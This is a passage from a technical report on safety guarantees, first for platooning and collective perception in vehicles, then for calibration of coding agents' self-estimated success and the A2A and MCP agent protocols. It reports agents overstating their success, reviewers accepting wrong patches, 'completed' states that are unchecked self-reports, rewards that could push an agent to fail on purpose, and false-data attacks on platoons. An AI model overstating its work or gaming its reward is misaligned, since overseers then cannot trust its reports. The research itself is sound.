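| All conditions hold, with a link delay below 100 ms | 78 km/h | 6 m/s² | 0.3 s | 19 m |

When the wheel-speed measurement fails, the leader withdraws its 2 km/h guarantee and offers the 4 km/h one. The follower's condition for the short gap is now false, but the condition for the medium gap is true, so it drops back by 2 metres. Losing the braking guarantee widens the gap much more. If the leader can no longer determine its load, for example, it may be unable to calculate how hard it can brake, and the follower has to drop back by 15 metres. If the link delay exceeds 300 ms, neither platooning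 guarantee applies and the follower has to end the platoon.

If the follower drives 2 m/s slower than the leader, it takes more than seven seconds to widen the gap from 25 to 40 metres. During that time, it is safe only if the leader's old braking limit still holds. It probably does, because a failed load sensor doesn't change the brakes. But a guarantee that expires as soon as its evidence fails would leave the follower too close with no guaranteed limit, so the guarantee should explicitly cover those seconds.

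*Provably Correct Safety Protocol for Cooperative Platooning* (Mair and Althoff, 2023) presents a protocol in which vehicles agree on a braking limit. The protocol keeps them safe before they have agreed, when a vehicle joins or leaves, and if communication fails.

### What vehicles tell each other about objects

A truck following another in a platoon needs a few values from that one truck, while a car approaching a blind junction could use everything that other vehicles' cameras and radars detect there. ETSI's *Collective Perception Service* (2023), a specification from the European telecommunications standards body, defines messages in which vehicles and roadside units broadcast lists of the objects they detect, including pedestrians and cars that have no radio.

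| Information about an object | Meaning | Example for a cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement time | Offset from the message's reference time, including the sensor's processing time | 150 ms earlier |
| Accuracy | A 95% margin for each position, speed or angle | Position within 0.5 m |
| Classification confidence (optional) | Probability of each type of object, at most 100% in total | 80% cyclist, 15% pedestrian |
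| Object perception quality (optional) | A score from 0 to 15 | 12 |

The receiver has to combine the accuracy with the measurement time. If the message arrives 50 ms after its reference time, the cyclist's position is 200 ms old. At 5 m/s, the cyclist has moved a metre in that time, twice the accuracy margin. The receiver can correct for this if it also has the cyclist's speed and direction, but the sender doesn't have to include them.

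The quality score is meant to express how likely it is that the object exists. It is the rounded-down average of three ratings, each from 0 to 15. One rises by a point for every 100 ms since the sender first detected the object. The others reflect the detector's confidence and how consistently it has detected the object. If a pedestrian has just stepped out from behind a van and the detector is 90% confident, the ratings are 0, 13 and 15, and the score is 9. If the detector has spent two seconds mistaking a bus-stop poster for a person, with the same confidence, the ratings are 15, 13 and 15, and the score is 14. A receiver that treated the score as a probability would consider the poster more likely than the pedestrian to be a real person.

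Scores from different makers are also hard to compare, because ETSI doesn't specify how each system should calculate its detector's confidence. To protect privacy, vehicles change their identifiers and renumber all the objects they report, so a receiver can't easily build the record of past reports it would need to correct for an overconfident sender.

An object missing from a message may still be on the road. Under the default settings, the sender leaves out objects with a quality score of 3 or less. It repeats a known car after one second, or sooner if the car has moved more than 4 metres, changed speed by more than 0.5 m/s or turned at least 4 degrees. When the radio channel is crowded, the sender can also drop the objects it ranks as least useful to others. To indicate that an area is empty, it has to describe the area separately, including its confidence of detecting objects there and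 whether other objects block the view.

The messages describe the sensors' types and fields of view, but they have no entry for the conditions under which an accuracy figure holds or for the rigour of the sender's safety checks. A receiver may learn that a cyclist's position is accurate to 0.5 metres, but not that the maker established this margin only in dry weather. A ConSert would include dry weather as a condition of the guarantee, which would lapse when it rained.

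### Estimating when a camera is likely to be wrong

A yes/no check can detect a broken wheel sensor. Image recognition is harder to check because it can fail while all the hardware works. An uncertainty wrapper is a separate component that estimates how likely a machine-learning model's current output is to be wrong, without needing access to the model's internals.

*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) illustrates the method with traffic sign recognition and separates three sources of uncertainty: too little training data, poor input, and driving outside the area the model was built for. If the model was built for Germany, for example, the wrapper can use GPS to check whether the car is in Germany.

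To estimate the effect of input quality, engineers run the model on test cases with known answers. A decision tree uses factors such as rain and darkness to divide the cases into groups with similar error rates. For each group, the wrapper stores an upper limit on the error rate at a chosen confidence level (*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, 2022). On the road, the wrapper finds the group that matches the current input and reports that group's limit.

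| Test images | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in clear daylight | 2 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 100 in heavy rain | 6 | 6.0% | 11.5% |

In this invented example, the model's overall error rate is 0.7%, which badly understates the risk in rain. The limit for rain is nearly twice the observed rate because the engineers tested only 100 images in rain. If they had tested 1,000 and found 60 errors, the limit would be about 7.4%.

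A wrapper's uncertainty estimate can serve as evidence for a ConSert. For example, if a guarantee requires an uncertainty below 1%, the sign recogniser meets that condition in daylight but not in heavy rain. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024), a paper from Fraunhofer IESE, suggests that vehicles in a platoon could keep a larger minimum distance when perception uncertainty is high. It also notes that wrappers often report uncertainty so high that vehicles would take precautions too often.

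One remedy is to combine several images of the same sign. If each of three images has an 11.5% chance of error and the errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is 3.7%. But a raindrop on the lens can spoil all three, so the real improvement may be much smaller. The decision tree can also make the reported uncertainty jump abruptly, a problem the 2022 study tries to reduce. Slightly heavier rain can move an image into the next group and raise its reported uncertainty from 0.6% to 11.5%, although the image has barely changed.

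### When the conditions are true and the gap is still too short

ConSerts cover only the variants that engineers foresaw, as *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* acknowledges. If the follower reaches an icy patch where it can brake at only 3 m/s² while the leader is still on dry road, the safe gap grows to 60 metres. None of the three conditions for the short gap involves the road surface, so they all remain true and the follower stays at 25 metres. Engineers can add a check for ice, or assume weaker brakes from the start and accept a longer gap on every journey, but neither helps with a hazard they did not foresee.

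Two checks can also fail together. The leader's best guarantee relies on wheel sensors and engine speed because they are different measurements. But if the driven wheels spin on a slippery road, both may give too high a speed. This is dangerous because the follower then overestimates how far the leader will travel before it stops. ENSEMBLE's *Final version Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment and Functional Safety Concept* (2022), a study of truck platooning, lists malfunctions from common failures separately from those of communication, braking and steering.

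The sender and receiver may also share a weakness. If two cars each independently miss one pedestrian in 100, both miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 cases. If they use the same recognition software and it fails on the same people, both miss the pedestrian once in 100. The second car then adds no protection, even if both report high confidence that the road is clear.

False messages are another danger. ETSI requires senders to sign their messages, and the receiver checks that the sender had permission to send them. But a signature doesn't show that the contents are true, since a faulty or hacked car can sign a false report. ETSI suggests that comparing enough independent sources may expose manipulated data, but it makes plausibility checks on received data optional.

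In a platoon, the follower can check the leader's distance and speed with its own radar, but it can't check the leader's braking limit until the leader brakes. If the leader falsely reports a limit of 5 m/s² instead of 9.81, the follower follows at 17 metres when it should stay 40 metres back. Lyons, Boldrer and Ferranti (2026), in *Distributed Attack-Resilient Platooning Against False Data Injection*, propose a controller that combines data received by radio with a distance rule based on the vehicle's own sensors. They derive a guarantee against rear-end collisions even if false radio data goes undetected. The guarantee depends on the sensors, so it doesn't cover an attack on both the sensors and the radio link.

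### How far deployment has come

ConSerts still appear to be mainly a research method. Fraunhofer IESE's *ConSerts* presents them as a way to assure networks of systems while they operate, and Reich and colleagues demonstrated the engineering steps on an industrial case study. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* identifies the lack of common formats for exchanging safety information as a major obstacle and finds that current safety standards give too little guidance on cooperating automated systems.

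Collective perception is further along because it has a published message format. *Collective Perception* (2023) describes a working version in two street-legal automated test cars, which the researchers used to measure delays in the field. In November 2024, ETSI published a specification for tests that makers can use to check whether their equipment works together. More ambitious cooperation is still at the simulation stage. *CoSafe* (2026) uses simulated traffic to evaluate a system in which vehicles with different driving software help each other avoid hazards, including when messages arrive late or not at all.

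## Coding agents that estimate their own chance of success

A coding agent makes dozens of decisions before it produces a result, whereas a traffic-sign recogniser makes one per image. Given a bug description, the agent reads a project's files, runs commands, edits code and delivers the changes as a patch. A developer then decides whether to merge, review or discard the patch. Researchers can check an agent's confidence against hidden tests that show whether the patch works. Developers usually have no such tests, so a reliable estimate from the agent would save them a lot of reviewing.

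### Four ways to get a confidence value

The simplest method is to ask the agent for the probability that its patch is correct. The prompt can tell the agent to finish with this number, or a second request can show the same model the finished patch and ask for it. Any model can do this, and it takes only a few extra words or one review. The resulting figure, known as verbalized confidence, tends to be too high. This may be partly because an agent that has already committed to an action has an incentive to justify it rather than criticise it, as *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests.

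A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program can estimate an agent's confidence by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities of the tokens the agent wrote, over the last step or the whole run. This takes almost no extra computation, but the provider has to reveal the probabilities. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that most providers of leading models don't.

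The average token probability measures how predictable the text was, not whether the patch works. An unusual but harmless variable name lowers it, and in a long run, a bad guess may barely change it. If an agent writes 99 tokens at a probability of 0.99 and one at 0.10, the average (a geometric mean) is still 0.97, even if the low-probability token led the agent to the wrong file.

Agreement between repeated samples is a third source of confidence. A program gives the model the same task several times and measures how often the results match. Short answers are easy to compare, but the same explanation can take many forms. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, therefore groups answers by meaning before measuring how spread out they are:

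H = −Σ q log q

Here q is the share of answers in each group. Suppose a model explains a login bug ten times in ten different wordings, and the cause it gives is an expired session in eight of them and the password check in the other two. With natural logarithms, H is 0.50, while full agreement would give 0. If the program counted each wording as a separate answer, H would be 2.30, the same as for ten different explanations.

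If one run takes 15 minutes, sampling ten patches takes two and a half hours of computing, and the program still has to work out which patches behave alike. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* instead compares the steps that agents take. In 8,000 runs on 200 factual questions, four models were right 82% to 87% of the time when their repeated runs followed at most two different paths, and 41% to 65% of the time when they followed four or more. The AUROC for detecting failures was 0.62 to 0.78. Comparing runs can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

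A separate model can learn to predict success from earlier runs with known outcomes. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) describes one that reads the agent's internal activations at each action. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) uses a small draft model that reads the agent's text and assigns its own probabilities to it. If the resulting estimate of success is too low, the agent replans, and after a set number of retries it gives up and returns a low-confidence flag. This second paper counts code as successful if it runs without raising an error, even if it gives the wrong answer.

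| Method | Extra cost per task | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a number | A few words, or one review | Ordinary use of the model |
| Token probabilities | Almost none | The probabilities, which many providers withhold |
| Agreement between ten samples | Nine more runs, plus the comparison | Ordinary use of the model |
| Separate trained model | Little, once somebody has graded enough past runs | Graded outcomes, and often token probabilities or internal activations |

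*Beyond Confidence* (2026) found no single measure that was consistently reliable across the code tasks and models it covered.

### Three models on one hundred tasks

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (February 2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues report the most detailed test of asking coding agents to estimate their chance of success. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks from real projects whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. Agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted all 100. For each attempt, a second agent built on the same model estimated the probability of success. Because the model was the same, differences between its estimates came from the information it was given and how the question was worded.

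Before the work, the estimating agent saw the task and the project's files. During the work, it saw the partial attempt after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch. It could read and search files but not run code or tests. In a variant of the final review, it was told to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
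| True success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate with the bug-finding prompt | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| AUROC with the bug-finding prompt | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

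The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. All three models greatly overestimated their success at every stage in the table. Their discrimination was also poor, although the intervals are wide because each model solved only 22 to 35 tasks. Only one interval, for Claude with the bug-finding prompt, lies entirely above 0.5, the value for chance.

A receiver who ignored the estimates and assumed the average success rate for every patch would have had a better (lower) Brier score. For GPT, a constant estimate of 35% scores 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.23, whereas the model's own estimates scored 0.33 before the work and 0.40 after it. Assuming the average also beats every set of estimates in the table for the other two models. However, the receiver would need past results to know the average.

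For each model, the estimate made before the work distinguished successes from failures slightly better than the standard review of the finished patch. One possible explanation is that reviewers become more confident when they see a plausible patch. In a task about a web browser's dark mode, the first estimate was 45%, because the agent might not find the exact name of a setting. After reading the patch, the reviewer raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. However, none of the individual differences in AUROC is statistically significant. The preprint's abstract includes a caution about this, but the conference abstract by Kaddour and colleagues omits it.

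The agents' confidence fell as they worked, but it fell about as much on tasks they solved as on tasks they failed. Claude's average estimate went from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and GPT's went from 67% to 47%. Claude's estimates fell slightly more on its successes, by 46 points compared with 38 on its failures. A developer who stopped every run in which confidence dropped would have stopped many successful ones. Gemini's AUROC improved during the work, from 0.49 to 0.64, but its average estimate was still 67% at three quarters.

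The bug-finding prompt told the reviewer to look for edge cases, gaps and ways the patch could fail, instead of asking whether it was correct. In one task, the agent had to make a library catalogue return a new identifier. The standard reviewer gave the one-line patch an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-finding reviewer gave it 25% because it noticed that another function would drop the identifier from the output, and the patch did fail. With the bug-finding prompt, ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. Each bug-finding review cost $0.52, compared with $0.23 for a standard review.

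Some of that improvement came from lower estimates alone. Subtracting the same amount from every estimate improves an overconfident agent's calibration, even though it adds no information about which patches are wrong. GPT's estimates fell by 12 points on bad patches and 11 on good ones, so the prompt did little more than lower all of them. Claude's fell by 16 points on bad patches and 8 on good ones, and Gemini's by 18 and 5. The larger drops on bad patches suggest the prompt helped those two models find real faults, although neither difference is statistically significant.

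Agreement between different models did not mean they were right either. Before starting, all three predicted the same result, success or failure, for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

### What a threshold of 0.7 lets through

Suppose a team merges every patch with an estimated chance of success of at least 0.7 and sends the rest to a developer. The three models succeeded 28% of the time on average, so about 72 of every 100 patches would be bad. Under standard review, 72% of bad patches had estimates that high, so the team would merge about 52 of the 72 and send only about 20 to a developer.

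Even if all 28 good patches clear the threshold, 65% of the 80 merged patches are broken. If good patches clear it no more often than bad ones, 72% are broken, the same share as if the team had merged every patch without reviewing it.

If a human review costs 30 and a bad merge costs 100, the rule for acting alone sets the threshold at 0.7. The 52 bad patches then cost 5,200, and reviewing the 20 or more patches below the threshold costs at least 600. Reviewing all 100 patches would cost 3,000 if the developer is always right, so the team pays almost twice as much by following the rule correctly as it would by ignoring the estimates and reviewing everything.

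The bug-finding prompt lowers the share of failures rated 0.7 or higher to 45%, so about 32 bad patches get through. The total cost is then at least 4,400, still well above the cost of reviewing every patch.

### What rescaling can repair

Platt scaling corrects miscalibrated estimates by fitting two constants, a and b, to a record of past estimates and outcomes. It replaces each estimate s with:

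1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

With a = 1 and b = −1.35, for example, an estimate of 0.9 becomes 0.39 and one of 0.6 becomes 0.32. As long as a is positive, the estimates stay in the same order. AUROC depends only on that order, so it doesn't change.

Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to GPT's standard reviews, which reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, far below the bug-finding prompt's 0.30. But AUROC was still only 0.58, so the estimates barely separated good patches from bad ones. Calibrated estimates that weak have to stay fairly close to 35%. Few if any patches would clear a threshold of 0.7, and the developer would have to review nearly all of them, as with the flat sender of refund decisions.

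Kaddour and colleagues don't say whether they fitted and tested the scaling on the same tasks. If they did, the ECE of 0.01 understates the error on new tasks. Even with perfect scaling, the success rates of two separate sets of 100 tasks would differ by about five percentage points on average by chance, and ECE can't be smaller than the gap between the average estimate and the success rate. An ECE of 0.01 therefore looks more like it came from the tasks used for fitting, or from pooled cross-validation results, than from a fresh set. The limit on discrimination holds in either case.

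*Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports a test that used five-fold cross-validation, fitting the correction on four fifths of the data and testing it on the remaining fifth, in rotation. On two sets of programming problems, the correction greatly reduced the Brier score, but the corrected probabilities were hardly better than predicting the average pass rate every time. *Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* reports a similar result for agents on another benchmark, where Platt scaling barely changed the AUROC but strongly changed a score that also reflects calibration.

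A correction can improve discrimination only if it uses information that the original estimate lacks. The method in *Confidence Comes from Experience* gets this information from the model's past results. It retrieves 50 cases in which the model attempted a similar task with a similar stated confidence, and calculates the share that succeeded. It then shows the model these cases, prompts it for a new estimate, and averages that estimate with the success rate. An agent that gives 0.9 for both database changes and spelling fixes can therefore end up with a different estimate for each.

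Averaged over four models, this method had the best AUROC and the lowest ECE of the methods compared on each of nine benchmarks, including about 500 coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified. On agent tasks, leaving out the least confident 10% of cases raised the success rate by up to 8.7 points. The model generates its answer only once, but someone has to grade its past work.

### A calibrator that reads the whole run

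An agent's last step can look confident even though an earlier one went wrong. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, published a calibrator in January 2026 that uses the token probabilities from every step. It condenses them into 48 figures, which describe:

- how confidence changes from one step to the next
- how much it varies within a step
- its level at the first and last steps
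- the length and structure of the run

A logistic model multiplies each figure by a fitted weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a probability. One version drops the figures that contribute little. Zhang, Xiong and Wu chose a simple model because each training example is a full agent run that someone has to pay for and grade. With 100 to 400 runs of factual questions, its errors were smaller and varied less than those of neural networks.

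The table compares the agents' stated confidence with the version that uses fewer figures.

| Benchmark | ECE, stated | ECE, calibrator | AUROC, stated | AUROC, calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

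Unlike Platt scaling, the calibrator can change the order of the estimates. On the first two benchmarks, it was clearly better at distinguishing successes from failures. On Humanity's Last Exam, the calibration error fell by 95%, but the AUROC rose by only 0.03.

Calibration can also fail when the task changes. Zhang, Xiong and Wu fitted a calibrator on multiple-choice questions and applied it to Humanity's Last Exam without further training. It ranked successes above failures as well as a calibrator fitted to that exam did (AUROC 0.645), but its probabilities were much less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.504 instead of 0.031. A general calibrator fitted on seven benchmarks did better on an eighth, GAIA, which tests planning and tool use. Its probabilities were better calibrated than those of a calibrator fitted on GAIA itself (ECE 0.118 compared with 0.142), but its ranking was worse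 (AUROC 0.647 compared with 0.686).

None of the eight benchmarks involves patching a software project, so the benefit for coding agents is untested. The grades came from another language model, which agreed with human experts in 90% to 95% of the cases checked, so some grades are wrong. A team can't use the calibrator with a model whose provider withholds token probabilities.

### Rewarding an agent for an honest estimate

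Training can also change the number that the agent reports in the first place. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, published in October, trained agents to state, with every action, the probability that the whole attempt would succeed. The agent earned a reward for succeeding and another for the accuracy of its estimate. If c is the estimate and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the accuracy reward is one minus the squared error in the Brier score:

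1 − (c − Y)²

If the attempt has a true probability p of success, the agent earns 1 − (1 − c)² with probability p and 1 − c² otherwise. The expected reward is:

p[1 − (1 − c)²] + (1 − p)(1 − c²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

Only the last term depends on the estimate, and it is zero when c = p. Any other estimate lowers the average reward. If the true chance is 0.3, an estimate of 0.3 earns 0.79 on average and an estimate of 0.9 earns 0.43. A scoring rule is called strictly proper if reporting the true probability is the only way to get the highest average reward.

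Many reasonable-looking rewards lack this property. Suppose the reward were one minus the absolute difference between the estimate and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. If the true chance of success were 0.3, the agent would receive an average reward of 0.58 for reporting 0.3, but 0.70 for reporting 0. It would learn to report 0 when success was less likely than failure and 1 when success was more likely.

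The accuracy reward alone could encourage an agent to fail on purpose, because an attempt that is certain to fail is easy to predict. The reward for success prevents this. If success earns 1 and the estimate is honest, the expected total reward is p + 1 − p(1 − p) = 1 + p², where p is the chance of success. This total rises with p, so the agent always expects a higher reward when it is more likely to succeed.

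Hathidara's live training departed slightly from the pure rule because each version added a small bonus, either to spread the estimates out or to keep them away from 0 and 1. With the bonus for estimates near 50%, an agent with a 20% chance of success does best by reporting about 29%, so the reward favors nearly honest estimates.

The main live test used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. The agent attempted each training task six times, and each attempt's outcome served as the label for all of that attempt's steps.

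| | Before training | After training, four versions |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 20% | 19–20% |
| ECE over all steps | 0.42 | 0.05–0.12 |
| AUROC over the first three steps | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Success rate for the most confident 10% of early steps | 49% | 56–66% |

Much of the improvement in ECE came from the agent learning that success was rare. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, and its average estimate fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. The other two gains show that the agent also learned to recognise earlier which tasks it was likely to fail. It did not become measurably better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, so its confidence would be more useful for choosing which tasks to give it than for deciding when to interrupt an attempt. In a second text game, TextWorld, the estimates did begin to separate attempts at the same task during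 the first few steps.

An agent's position in the run can make such signals look better than they are. When Hathidara trained an agent on recorded runs in a simulated web shop, its AUROC rose from 0.46 to 0.85, but a predictor using only the step number and output length reached 0.80. After controlling for both, the trained agent's AUROC was still 0.81 in the web shop, but only 0.63 and 0.68 in the two text games.

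The experiments included no coding tasks and no model larger than 14 billion parameters. The method also requires changing the model's weights, which is possible for its developer and for users of open models, but not for a team that rents a closed one.

### Results on newer models

Kaddour and colleagues tested agents' estimates of their own success before, during and after the work. No published study appears to have repeated this test on models released since spring 2026. The closest results measure somewhat different things.

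In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation, then score their own work from 0 to 100. Hidden tests determined the true score. The agents were estimating how much of the program worked, not the probability that it was correct. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by 20 points on average. In a later experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol usually overrated itself, sometimes giving a score in the mid-90s to work that scored below 50. Opus 5 more often underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. But both models estimated about 70 for failed attempts to rebuild the PHP programming language, when the true scores were 7 and 14.5.

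Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked agents to estimate their probability of success on command-line tasks, but only before they started. GLM-5.2, a large open model, overestimated its success by 13 points on one benchmark and 15 on another. Qwen3.5-9B, a small one, was off by 38 and 41. On one task, both models predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts (81%) and Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32. GLM-5.2's estimates were closer partly because it succeeded more often, which makes an optimistic guess more accurate. On the easier benchmark, GLM-5.2's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.21. Always predicting its actual success rate of 73% would have scored 0.20 or better.

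Results also differ between developers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that on a question-answering test, GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time, whereas Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find.

The newest coding results, from November 2026, concern verdicts rather than probabilities. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 accept or reject 90 patches for Django, a framework for building websites. All the patches had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong by stricter standards. Unlike the reviewers in February's test, these could write and run their own tests. The models accepted 65% to 78% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% to 51% at high effort. Some of those acceptances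 may be defensible, because for 32 of the 55 patches the bug report may not require the behaviour that the failing test checks.

Across all three models and effort levels, the reviewers rejected 41% of the wrong patches and 9% of the correct ones. In this sample, 88% of the rejected patches were wrong, but the sample contained unusually many wrong patches. Shen and colleagues calculate that about 17% of the Django patches that pass the ordinary tests fail the stricter ones. If the reviewers performed equally well on that mix, only about half of their rejections would be right, and an accepted patch would have an 89% chance of being correct, up from 83% before review.

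## What the A2A and MCP agent protocols can express

A confidence estimate helps another program only if the message that delivers the work has a place for it and both programs interpret it the same way. Two open protocols now define the messages that many agents use. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google developed and later donated to the Linux Foundation, lets one agent give a task to another and follow its progress. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, lets an agent use tools and read data that other programs provide.

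A shop's support agent might use both MCP and A2A to deal with a double charge. It reads the customer's account through MCP and asks a payment company's agent through A2A whether one of the two payments is a duplicate. If it is, the shop's agent refunds it.

MCP names its versions by date. The current version is 2026-07-28. The target date for the next is 30 March 2027 (Model Context Protocol, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, 2026). A2A version 1.0.1 came out in May 2026 (Kang and Diponegoro, *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, 2026). Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists the fields and states of A2A's version 1 messages.

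### One A2A task from start to finish

The client is the agent that requests a task, and the remote agent is the one that performs it. The client first reads the remote agent's Agent Card, a file that lists its identity, skills, address and security requirements. Google Cloud describes a skill as a set of behaviours that the agent is "likely to succeed at", but the card has no field for stating how likely success is. The remote agent's owner can sign the card cryptographically, which shows who issued it but doesn't show that the agent has the listed skills.

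The client then sends a message, and the remote agent usually creates a task. The task has an identifier, a status, a history of messages and a set of artifacts, which are the outputs. The status consists of a state, an optional message and the time at which the agent recorded it. Besides a value for "unspecified", there are eight states:

| State | Meaning | Duplicate payment example |
|---|---|---|
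| Submitted | The remote agent has acknowledged the task | The payment company's agent receives the question at 14:00 |
| Working | The agent is processing the task | It reads the payment records at 14:01 |
| Input required | The agent needs more input to go on | It asks at 14:03 whether the customer placed one order or two |
| Authentication required | The agent needs credentials to go on | It asks for a login to the shop's order system |
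| Completed | The task finished successfully | It reports a duplicate at 14:20 |
| Failed | The task finished with an error | The payment records are offline |
| Cancelled | Somebody stopped the task before it finished | The shop's agent calls it off because a colleague has already paid |
| Rejected | The agent decided not to do the task | The payments are too old for the agent to examine |

Completed, failed, cancelled and rejected are final states. The two "required" states only interrupt the task, which continues once the agent has what it asked for. By default, the client's request waits until the task reaches a final or interrupted state. The client can instead ask for an immediate reply and then check back, keep a connection open for updates, or receive them at a web address.

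According to A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a request to cancel a task may fail because the task has already finished or because the remote agent does not support cancellation at that stage. A client that asks to cancel a payment task should therefore check the task's resulting state before anyone pays by hand.

Repeated messages carry a similar risk. The remote agent may use each message's identifier to recognise duplicates, but the specification doesn't require this. If the connection drops just after the shop's agent requests a refund, and the shop's agent sends the request again, the remote agent might pay twice. A client can reduce the risk by listing its recent tasks before it resends a message.

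### What "completed" leaves out

In A2A, "completed" is the remote agent's own report that it finished successfully, and no standard field shows whether anyone checked the result. If the three coding agents tested on 100 programming tasks had returned every patch through A2A as "completed", about 72% of the completed tasks would have been wrong. Like the valid flag on Qantas 72, the state is reliable only if the sender detects its own mistakes.

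A2A also has no state between success and failure. Suppose the payment company's agent finds two payments for the same amount but can't establish whether the customer placed one order or two. It can choose "completed" and explain the doubt in the text of its answer, but a program that reads only the state would treat this as a normal result. Or it can choose "failed" and withhold a finding that might still be useful. OPC UA has the severity "Uncertain" for such cases.

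The timestamp is also easy to misread, because it gives the time when the agent recorded the status, not when it observed the facts. In the example, the agent read the payment records at 14:01, waited for an answer about the orders and finished at 14:20. A receiver that counts from the timestamp would treat the finding as new, although its evidence is 19 minutes old. At the 1% chance of change per minute assumed for refunds, a finding that was 97% likely to be right at 14:01 is about 80% likely to be right at 14:20, far below the threshold for paying.

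For simple requests, the remote agent may reply with a single message instead of creating a task. The message has no state and no standard timestamp, so a claim such as "the customer paid twice" would arrive with no indication of when it was true.

Once a task has reached a final state, the remote agent has no standard way to withdraw the result. The update stream closes, and a client that tries to subscribe again gets an error. Notification settings only have to last until the task is complete. If the bank reverses one of the payments at 14:25, the payment company's agent can't use the finished task to tell the shop. The shop's agent could fetch the task again or send a new message that refers to the old task by its identifier, but it would have to do so unprompted.

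An agent could get around this by sending its finding as an artifact and keeping the task in the "working" state as long as the shop needs the finding. It could then send an updated artifact if something changed. But a client using the default setting would keep waiting for the task to end, and "working" would no longer show whether the answer was ready.

### Asking a person and handing over the task

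In June 2026, Kang and Diponegoro examined A2A, MCP and three other agent protocols for six features that agents would need to make group decisions under an organisation's rules. They marked one of these, human escalation, "Absent" in all five protocols. They define it as conditions and mechanisms for routing decisions to human authority. They note that an A2A client can send a task to an agent with a person behind it, but they regard this as ordinary routing because nothing specifies when it should happen.

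Kang and Diponegoro don't mention A2A's input-required state, which provides at least part of such a mechanism. The remote agent can stop, ask the client a question, wait for hours if necessary, and resume with the answer. The A2A specification also lists supporting tasks that involve a person as one of its goals. Kang and Diponegoro mark a feature "Partial" when a protocol covers some of its definition and "Absent" when it covers none, so "Partial" seems the better mark by their criteria.

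They are right about the rest of the definition. The state's description refers to "user input", but in A2A the user is whoever sends messages from the client's side, which may be another program. When the payment company's agent asks whether the customer placed one order or two, the shop's agent could guess "one" without consulting anyone. The task would resume as usual, and no standard field would show whether the answer was a guess or came from a supervisor.

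Kang and Diponegoro illustrate what they want with an invented message about whether a system design meets compliance rules. The message refers the decision to a vice-president of engineering because the agents' average confidence is below 0.6, and includes the disputed claim and an objection to it. An A2A agent can put the disputed claim in the text of its question, but A2A has no standard field for the threshold that triggered the question or for the person who has to answer.

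For MCP, the two authors discuss a comparable feature, elicitation, which lets a tool's provider ask the user for information. They discount it because it collects input and doesn't pass a decision to someone with authority. They used the November 2025 version. In the current version, a program that needs more information returns an "input required" result with its questions, and the client repeats the original request with the answers, according to the list of changes from Model Context Protocol (2026). Model Context Protocol also requires the client software to show the user which program is asking and offer clear ways to decline or cancel. These rules do more than A2A to put the question before a person. But they don't ensure that the person has the knowledge or authority to answer, and the question has no standard field for the program's uncertainty.

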